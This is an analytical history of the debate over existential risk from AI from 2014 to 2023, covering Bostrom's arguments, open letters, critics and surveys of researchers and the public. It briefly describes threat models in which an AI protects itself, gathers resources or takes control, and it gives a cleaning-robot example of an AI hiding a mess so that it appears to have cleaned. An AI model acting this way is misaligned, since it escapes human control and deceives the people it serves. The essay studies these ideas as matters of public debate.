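On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by three physicists (Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The article used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce the subject, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". It said AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term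 effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". It argued that people would surely prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on AI's dangers.

The newspaper's headline named only Hawking, leaving out Russell, the only one of the four scientists who worked on AI. TechRadar covered the article under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, although the scientists had mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only as an example of recent progress. In a blog post, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom guessed from the style that Tegmark had started the project and done the writing (Haggstrom 2014).

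Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a *New York Times* best-seller, although The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) calls it "a dense meditation". *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book's argument in detail. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as capable as Einstein's could want only to count blades of grass. His "instrumental convergence thesis", the third step of the argument set out earlier, holds that most goals give a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. If both are true, designers have to choose the goals of a superintelligence with great care. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

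Bostrom also argued that a machine might quickly go from human level to far beyond it. He described its rate of improvement as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). After a "crossover point", the system does most of this work itself, so the effort grows with its intelligence, *I*. If effort is proportional to *I* and the difficulty stays the same, the rate of improvement is also proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to *I*, progress is steady. If the difficulty rises faster, progress slows.

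Brundage collected three doubts about this part of the book. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so a single project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that technologies progress faster with more funding, which makes it less obvious that more effort would produce an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that growing complexity might stall AI progress. Brundage still concluded that Bostrom had refuted the idea that society could safely ignore the subject for now. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that catastrophe is likely, and it doesn't depend on a fast take-off.

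Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Gates wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. He expected the danger to come a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs.

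These short remarks mostly left out the second step of the argument, which explains why a machine might have the wrong aims. Hawking told the BBC that AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. Someone who heard only that had little to assess except Hawking's reputation. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for such a signal, which people rely on instead of weighing the argument themselves.

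Ingham and Mollard (2014) began *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency AFP, with the killer machines of three films, then asked experts about Hawking's statement. The French AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called it "over the top" and said there was no data behind it. Tony Cohn of Leeds University expected full AI to take many decades. Bostrom agreed that the threat was not immediate but expected machines to surpass people eventually, with "significant existential risks".

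Later that month Luke Muehlhauser, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), tried to correct the impression the coverage had left. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he explained that the case for acting did not depend on powerful AI being close. He and Bostrom expected it later than most AI scientists did, but they thought making it safe might take decades too. They also did not expect a machine to "wake up" and turn malicious.

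### The open letter and its headlines

In the first days of January 2015, about 70 researchers met at a hotel in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a new charity whose founders included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, and it invited no reporters. On 11 January the institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which said that AI was making steady progress and might help to end disease and poverty. It called for research on "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, though an attached list of research topics had a section on superintelligence.

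CNET, a technology news site, ran its story under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Statt (2015) opened the story with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he put decades away. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was also inaccurate, because the signatories had asked for more research and had not promised to restrain any. The BBC story ended with Hawking's warning from December. AFP's headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), was accurate.

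Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of lying to their readers. Bart Selman, who helped write the Future of Life Institute's own open letter on AI, told the magazine that one purpose of that letter was to calm the hysteria in the press. He thought a few people should study superintelligence, but said it was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence.

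The reporters had some basis for their account, however. The institute's stated purpose was to reduce existential risks. Hawking and Musk sat on its scientific advisory board, and TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* reported that the actor Morgan Freeman, who had appeared in *Transcendence*, did too. A few days after the letter came out, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research and spoke of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. The *Popular Science* writer then added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

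The letter's mild wording allowed people with very different views to sign it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who both thought the talk of doom was exaggerated. The long list of names was good evidence that AI researchers thought safety research was respectable, but the public could learn almost nothing from it about how many of them feared a catastrophe.

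### What Twitter users associated with AI

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began to connect AI with risk. They interpreted the data using Kasperson and colleagues' theory of social amplification. The association was mostly with existential risk, and it became popular only after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk made his remark at MIT and Hawking gave his BBC interview. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements, rather than actual disasters, had driven the change.

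Automated systems had already caused accidents that might have alarmed people. On 6 May 2010 trading programs contributed to a "flash crash" in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital sent many unintended orders to the stock market and nearly bankrupted the company. Kasperson and colleagues expected accidents of this kind to cause alarm, because the people in charge seemed not to understand their own systems. But few people thought of trading software as "artificial intelligence", and nobody as famous as Hawking warned that these accidents were a sign of worse to come.

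The study's evidence about causes is mainly timing, and several things happened at about the same time. *Superintelligence* was in bookshops, *Transcendence* had been in cinemas, and neural networks were improving quickly. Tracing how the messages spread from user to user would better test whether Musk and Hawking started the change, but Neri and Cozman left that to later research. The content of the tweets still supports their explanation, because Musk and Hawking had spoken of extinction, which better image recognition would not by itself bring to mind.

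Other evidence suggests that the change was limited. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared Twitter posts about AI by ordinary users and experts, and found that both groups were positive overall, though the experts were somewhat less so. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a database of English-language news and found that the number of articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk" rose noticeably only from about 2017. The famous figures seem to have changed what people meant when they called AI risky, without making most of those who discussed AI pessimistic about it.

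It is debatable whether Hawking and Musk were experts on AI. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) calls them "expanding experts", people whose undoubted expertise in one field lends authority to what they say about another. Galanos traced their statements through the press from 2014 to 2018 and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found an "overall absence" of AI experts in these debates and recommended that governments bring them in.

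The headlines focused on famous people from outside AI, but AI researchers were also behind the warnings. Russell had co-written the *Independent* article, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had long said in public that advanced AI could be dangerous. When *AI Magazine* printed the open letter later in 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), it listed ten authors, all of whom worked in AI. Editors gave Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk more prominence because readers knew who they were.

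### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then led research at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known rebuttal in 2015. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become overcrowded one day, but nobody has set foot there, so nobody can do useful work on the problem now. In its strongest form, the argument is that researchers who tried to make superintelligence safe in 2015 would be guessing at its design, and might neglect nearer problems such as lost jobs.

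Brundage's favourable review lends this some support, since he found none of Bostrom's better proposals for controlling a superintelligence detailed enough to carry out soon. But the comparison assumes that the problem would develop slowly. Settlers would see a Martian city filling up over decades, whereas a machine past Bostrom's crossover point might leave people little time to react. Russell later compared the situation instead to humanity preparing to move to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe there.

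In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), the Stanford researcher Geist argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offered an unworkable solution to a problem that probably did not exist. Geist put the burden of proof on Bostrom, saying that the claim that machines could gain "demonic powers" required extraordinary evidence, especially given how much trouble researchers had had in making machines intelligent at all. In *AI Dangers* (2017), the computer scientists Dubhashi and Lappin argued that believers in the singularity drew a false analogy between the exponential growth of computing power and the progress of AI. Neural networks had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but the two scientists thought a jump from there to superintelligence "more than fanciful".

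The demand for extraordinary evidence is fair if someone claims that machines will gain such powers. It is less fair to Brundage's reading of the book, which is that the risk is large enough to deserve study. Geist's own conclusion was close to this, because he agreed with Bostrom and Musk that it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously. Even his rebuttal, a review of Bostrom's book, reached some readers with Musk's name attached, because the technology site Slashdot linked to it under the heading *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*.

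The blogger Scott Alexander replied to such critics in May 2015. When he became interested in the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Once Hawking, Gates and Musk did, people objected that no real AI researcher agreed with them. Alexander listed well-known researchers who had written about extreme risk or about machines soon overtaking people, including Russell, Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

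Alexander's list disproved the claim that no real expert took the idea seriously, but it could not show what share of experts did, because he had gone looking for people who agreed. It also included some who were not really worried, such as Moravec, who welcomed the prospect of robots replacing humanity. Alexander's more useful observation was that the two sides mostly wanted the same thing. LeCun, a leading sceptic, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off but still wanted people to think about it and design precautions. Alexander thought the two sides disagreed about whether this work could wait until the danger was closer, and that the answer depended on how suddenly the danger might arrive.

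### Two surveys of AI researchers

A survey could in principle settle what AI researchers thought. Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how likely such machines were to be good or bad for humanity in the long run. The worst of the five possible outcomes was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

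| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI and its risks | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
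| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The overall estimate of an 18% chance of existential catastrophe depends heavily on who answered. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Weighted by the number of replies, these people put the chance at about 22%, compared with about 7% for the other two groups, the Greek association and the most-cited authors. Those two groups were more representative of the field as a whole, while the conference on human-level AI attracted people who already thought such machines worth building.

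People who thought the questions foolish may also have been less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused, saying that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, and three did. They compared these answers with the others only on the question of timing, so the check could not show whether people who stayed silent were less worried about catastrophe. Still, an average of 8% among some of the most-cited people in the field suggests that concern was not limited to outsiders. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

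Etzioni thought Bostrom's survey data was unreliable and ran his own survey in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that he sent one question to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are researchers honoured for a long record of important work. After quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, he asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

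Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" according to 92.5% of the fellows. *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September and stated in the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether they thought superintelligence was a threat. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and thought it would kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 300 years and thought it would be harmless. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Dafoe complained that Etzioni had completely misconstrued his answer. They added that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore any climate catastrophe more than 25 years away. They also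 pointed out that Etzioni's results on timing were consistent with those of Bostrom's survey. The most-cited authors in that survey had given a median date of 2050 for merely human-level machines, so one would expect most fellows to put superintelligence more than 25 years off.

Dafoe and Russell also overstated the data a little. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, and presented this as the evidence about "a threat to humanity" that Etzioni lacked. But only 29 of those authors replied, and the answer "on balance bad" could cover mass unemployment as well as extinction.

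Etzioni's question did measure urgency, and its result would have been useful to a newspaper reader who had gathered from the headlines that superintelligence was imminent. None of the 80 distinguished researchers expected it within ten years, and a quarter answered "never", rejecting the first step of the argument.

In a reply that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also told Inverse, an online magazine, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. Later, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he listed developments that would suggest human-level AI was near, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. His scepticism could therefore be tested, unlike Ng's comparison or Hawking's warning.

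### What the famous names gained and what they cost

The clearest gain was money. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of Musk's $10 million was to go to a research centre that Bostrom would lead. In December 2015 Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, partly because they feared what AI might do in the wrong hands. It is unclear whether this made the world safer, since OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race.

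The famous names also helped bring the subject to governments' attention, though governments did not necessarily agree with them. In October 2016 a White House report on AI discussed superintelligence and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. Etzioni found the report reassuring.

Because the warning came from famous people, critics could reject it without discussing the argument. *Popular Science* complained of "the same non-AI researchers", meaning Musk and Hawking, and it was right about their qualifications. A physicist's fame is poor evidence about how software will behave. But if expertise in AI is what matters, the agreement of Russell, an AI researcher, should count in the warning's favour, and critics who made this objection rarely mentioned him. Much of the debate became an argument about who counted as an expert, and the harder question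 of how much advance warning people would get received less attention than it deserved.

Celebrity support probably helped the advocates more than it hurt them. Few people had been listening before, so the advocates had little credibility with the public to lose. They had more to lose among AI researchers, but opinion there was already shifting for technical reasons, as Selman recalled. Many researchers also signed the open letter alongside Musk. No poll from these years measured whether the celebrities made the warnings more or less believable, so this judgement rests mainly on what people did.

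The letter's organisers tried to get both the credibility of experts and the attention that famous names bring. They put Russell and other AI researchers at the top of the list of signatories and Musk and Hawking much further down. But even AFP, whose headline was accurate, named Hawking first.

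## 2016–2022: the first surveys of the public and of researchers

Hawking and Musk had brought the warning to newspaper readers, but few pollsters had asked in detail what those readers thought of it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI did so in June 2018, when the polling firm YouGov put their questions to 2,000 American adults, according to the center's *Executive summary* of the results. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had already begun to survey people who publish research on machine learning.

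### Soon, powerful and near the bottom of the list

In the Center's *General attitudes toward AI*, 82% of Americans agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, and 6% disagreed. Responses were about the same whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both. Only 41% of Americans in the survey supported developing AI, and 22% opposed it. Europeans had answered the question about careful management similarly in 2017, and *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, later found 91% agreement across Europe and the United States.

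The public also expected powerful machines soon. The Center's *High-level machine intelligence* defines its subject as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028 and 70% by 2038. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for researchers in 2016. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the researchers. The researchers had been given a stricter definition, but Zhang and Dafoe didn't think this could explain such a large gap.

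More than four years before ChatGPT came out, 34% of respondents expected these machines to be bad for humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that included possible human extinction. About a quarter expected them to be good.

Yet the same people put AI near the bottom of a list of global risks. Each respondent saw five of 15 risks, all of which could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. They estimated how likely each was within ten years and rated its impact on a scale on which 2 meant moderate, 3 meant severe and 4 was the maximum. These are some of the averages from the Center's *Appendix C*:

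| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15, and only climate change had a lower impact score. Multiplying likelihood by impact puts AI last.

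The 45% itself means little, and the order of the risks is more informative. If all the estimates were right, about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within ten years. The middle answer option was 40–60%, and people who were unsure may have stayed close to it.

The low rank could be consistent with the other answers. People might agree that AI needs careful management without considering it especially dangerous, just as they might for power tools. The ten-year limit could also explain the low rank, because someone could expect high-level machines by 2028 but not expect damage from them until 2050. Zhang and Dafoe suggested this explanation and cited the 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome as support.

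The wording probably explains more. The average impact rating of 2.29 is a little worse than "moderate", which someone thinking of human extinction is unlikely to choose, so "harmful consequences of AI" must have made most people think of something smaller. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage, respondents rated surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and data privacy as most important and "critical AI systems failure" as least important, though the differences were small. If only high-level machines could do harm on this scale, a 45% chance of harm and a 54% chance of the machines would imply about an 80% chance that such machines would do harm if built. Yet only 34% of respondents expected the machines to be bad on balance. People were either thinking of other harms when they rated AI or had never connected those harms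 with high-level machines.

The top of the list fits the availability heuristic, since storms and hacked companies were often in the news. Infectious disease scored barely higher than AI on likelihood, less than two years before Covid-19. But the experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum that year also chose extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks as the three likeliest risks, and they too ranked the harmful effects of new technology low. The public's ranking is therefore better evidence that AI risk rarely came to mind than that lay people had a bias experts lacked. One American in eight chose extinction when a question offered it as an answer, but people did not think of it when a question left it out.

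Zhang and Dafoe also told some respondents about AI's threat to humanity before asking whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. This changed neither answer, but information about the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for military investment.

### Feelings in eight countries, and the values behind them

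*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey by the market research firm Ipsos of 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Google, which had an interest in the subject, but they left "AI" undefined and let people describe their feelings about it in their own words. Coders sorted the replies under 92 labels, including "AI takes over", and then gathered most of the labels into the four groups named in the title.

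People expected AI to change society a great deal. They hoped for better healthcare and worried about privacy and jobs. The most common view of AI's overall effect was that it could be good or bad "depending on what happens". This view helps explain how someone can support both AI and strict management of it. The samples came from online panels, which over-represent people in cities in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers meant to please.

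Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of a set of films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Most people were familiar with the idea of hostile machines, yet AI still came near the bottom of the 2018 list.

In April and May 2021, for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 people, mostly technology workers, who had just finished a graduate course in AI. They measured individualism and egalitarianism, two values taken from the work on cultural cognition by Kahan and others, along with general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", a distrust of new technology and the people who develop it. Participants gave their views on AI in general and on six uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons.

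The researchers used a structural equation model. They drew a diagram with arrows for the influences they expected, from values and demographic traits to the benefits people saw in AI, and from all of these to support for using and governing it. A computer then estimated the strength of each arrow by matching the correlations the diagram implied as closely as possible to those in the data. All four values were important. Perceived benefit affected support for using AI but not for governing it. The AI students were more supportive than the public of using AI, but not of regulating it.

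The finding about benefit limits what the affect heuristic can explain. If one overall feeling about AI determined all of people's opinions on it, those who liked AI would also see less need for rules. The importance of values is harder to interpret. By 2021 opinion on AI already had a cultural pattern, like informed opinion on nanotechnology in Kahan's experiment, but party loyalty did not yet play a big part. In 2018 Democrats had been somewhat keener than Republicans on developing AI, but the two parties did not differ significantly on high-level machines. The model also can't prove that values shape opinions about AI, since the researchers assumed this and measured both at the same time. None of the six uses involved losing control of a superintelligence.

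### Five per cent, three times

Müller and Bostrom had got most of their replies from people at conferences they organised or hosted. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, one of the doubters Brundage quoted on Bostrom's book, tried to survey the whole field. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all the 2016 questions. The 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds together.

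Participants were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" | Even chance of such machines by |
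|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 9% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% | 2047 |

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and others, which altered the questions and received 524 replies, the median was 2%. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, which used a different question, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

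ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner than they had in 2022, but the average chance they gave an extremely bad outcome fell. Progress in AI evidently shortened their timelines without making them more afraid. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority had already risen from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and rose only to 70% in 2023.

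AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", wording the question differently for randomly chosen groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in 2023 respondents gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause this. When the question added "within the next 100 years", the median was still 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean as 14.4%. When the question asked whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%.

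These answers can't all be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, although some researchers may have read the question as asking what would happen *if* people could not control AI. The gap appeared in both 2022 and 2023, so it is probably not chance.

Answers about timing were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. Researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing gave dates about 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. People with a record of accurate forecasting were much less worried than specialists in AI risk. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others, these "superforecasters" gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction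 by 2100, compared with 3% for the specialists.

In 2022, 59% of researchers surveyed said that concern about future risks from AI was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet a majority in the same survey gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. A researcher could hold both views, fearing loss of control while thinking most newspaper accounts of it were nonsense. But a reader who heard only the first finding would have got the wrong idea of what those researchers believed.

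Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, and in late 2025 its results were still "coming soon". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a different survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, 35% had said slower progress would make them most optimistic, but the questions are too different to show how far opinion moved.

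### Did the questions presuppose the threat?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a co-author of the 2015 open letter, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Almost any answer could then support an alarming headline. Dietterich wanted a careful analysis of each risk and doubted that respondents were doing one.

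His complaint about the assumption is correct for the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. A researcher who thinks high-level machines have a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of being disastrous if they do, puts the overall risk at 1%, but the survey would record 5%. The assumption is less of a problem for the questions about extinction, which did not require respondents to assume that such machines would exist and still produced medians of 5% and 10%. Even so, naming extinction in a question suggests that it is worth considering. An open question about the likely effects of AI would avoid this, but probably few people would answer it with a probability of extinction.

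Other critics worried about who took part. Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, helped pay for the survey. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited people who had published at the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply.

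Grace answered most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants received about $50, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried, the median would not change. However, this check covers only people who started the survey, and 85% of those invited never did. Grace's better evidence that activists didn't produce the 5% median is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median.

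But this defence makes Dietterich's other criticism stronger. If people who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may be a polite answer to a question about something unlikely and terrible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Karger's study also casts doubt on the figure, because the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI fell almost a millionfold when the researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that someone who meant 0.0001% would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

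Grace told *Scientific American* that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. She did not present the 5% as a reliable forecast. Alexander's list of worried researchers could not show how common they were. The surveys show that these researchers were more than a fringe, but are much too weak to establish whether the risk is 5%, 1% or 20%.

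### Biased algorithms and future machines

By 2022 researchers were also arguing about whose problems deserved attention, a dispute that had intensified in 2016. That May the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk, though the maker of COMPAS disputed the analysis. A month later the researcher Kate Crawford argued in *The New York Times* that AI had a "white guy problem". She wrote that the prominent men who feared superintelligence were free to worry about it because they did not face the discrimination that algorithms were already causing.

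In the same month, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot to illustrate accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid doing so, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. The paper did not discuss extinction. In the problems it described, as in Crawford's, a system did well on the measure its developers had chosen and badly on what people wanted.

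The two groups nevertheless grew apart, with their own conferences and funders. Researchers on fairness started a conference in 2018, and that year Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Effective altruists paid for much of the work on long-term risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten. At the end of 2020, Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Many who studied present harms took this as confirmation that the immediate danger was the power of the companies.

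Critics focused on AI's present harms thought those who worried about the long term neglected the people AI was already hurting and the firms responsible. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Those who worried about the long term thought their critics neglected scale and timing. They argued that a court can stop using biased software once someone exposes it, but nobody could correct a mistake that had ended human control. Waiting for victims before acting would fail in the case that mattered most to them.

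Each side was right about something the other tended to leave out. Present harms have victims who can be counted and named, so the evidence for them is better and they are easier to care about, but neither fact shows how large a future danger is. It was also fair to ask why rich donors were drawn to a speculative danger when it was hard to get attention for a documented one. Nobody had yet run experiments to test whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms.

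Surveys show a less tidy division than the argument suggested. In 2018, 25% of American women supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 39% of men, and people on low incomes were much less supportive than those on high incomes. Unease about advanced AI was evidently not confined to wealthy men, although people can oppose a technology without fearing extinction from it. Researchers did not divide neatly either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality, while 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

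## 2023: the extinction warning reaches the general public

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Until then, people who knew of the warning about AI had mostly encountered it in films or in news stories about Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Within a year, governments had discussed it at a summit and pollsters had asked thousands of Americans about it. Most of those polled agreed with the warning, but few worried about AI from day to day.

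### ChatGPT and the letter asking for a pause

Before ChatGPT, people mostly used AI without noticing, for example when software ranked their search results or flagged a suspicious card payment. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called this earlier AI "a largely invisible system" in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). She thought direct contact with newer AI had produced excitement and "a tremendous amount of anxiety".

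Her explanation fits the research on availability, because a machine that can converse gives people something to picture when they hear about superintelligence. But some of the rise in worry came before the famous warnings of 2023, and perhaps before ChatGPT. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day endanger the human race, up from 44% in 2015. Without a poll in between, nobody can tell how much of the increase came in the two months after ChatGPT's release.

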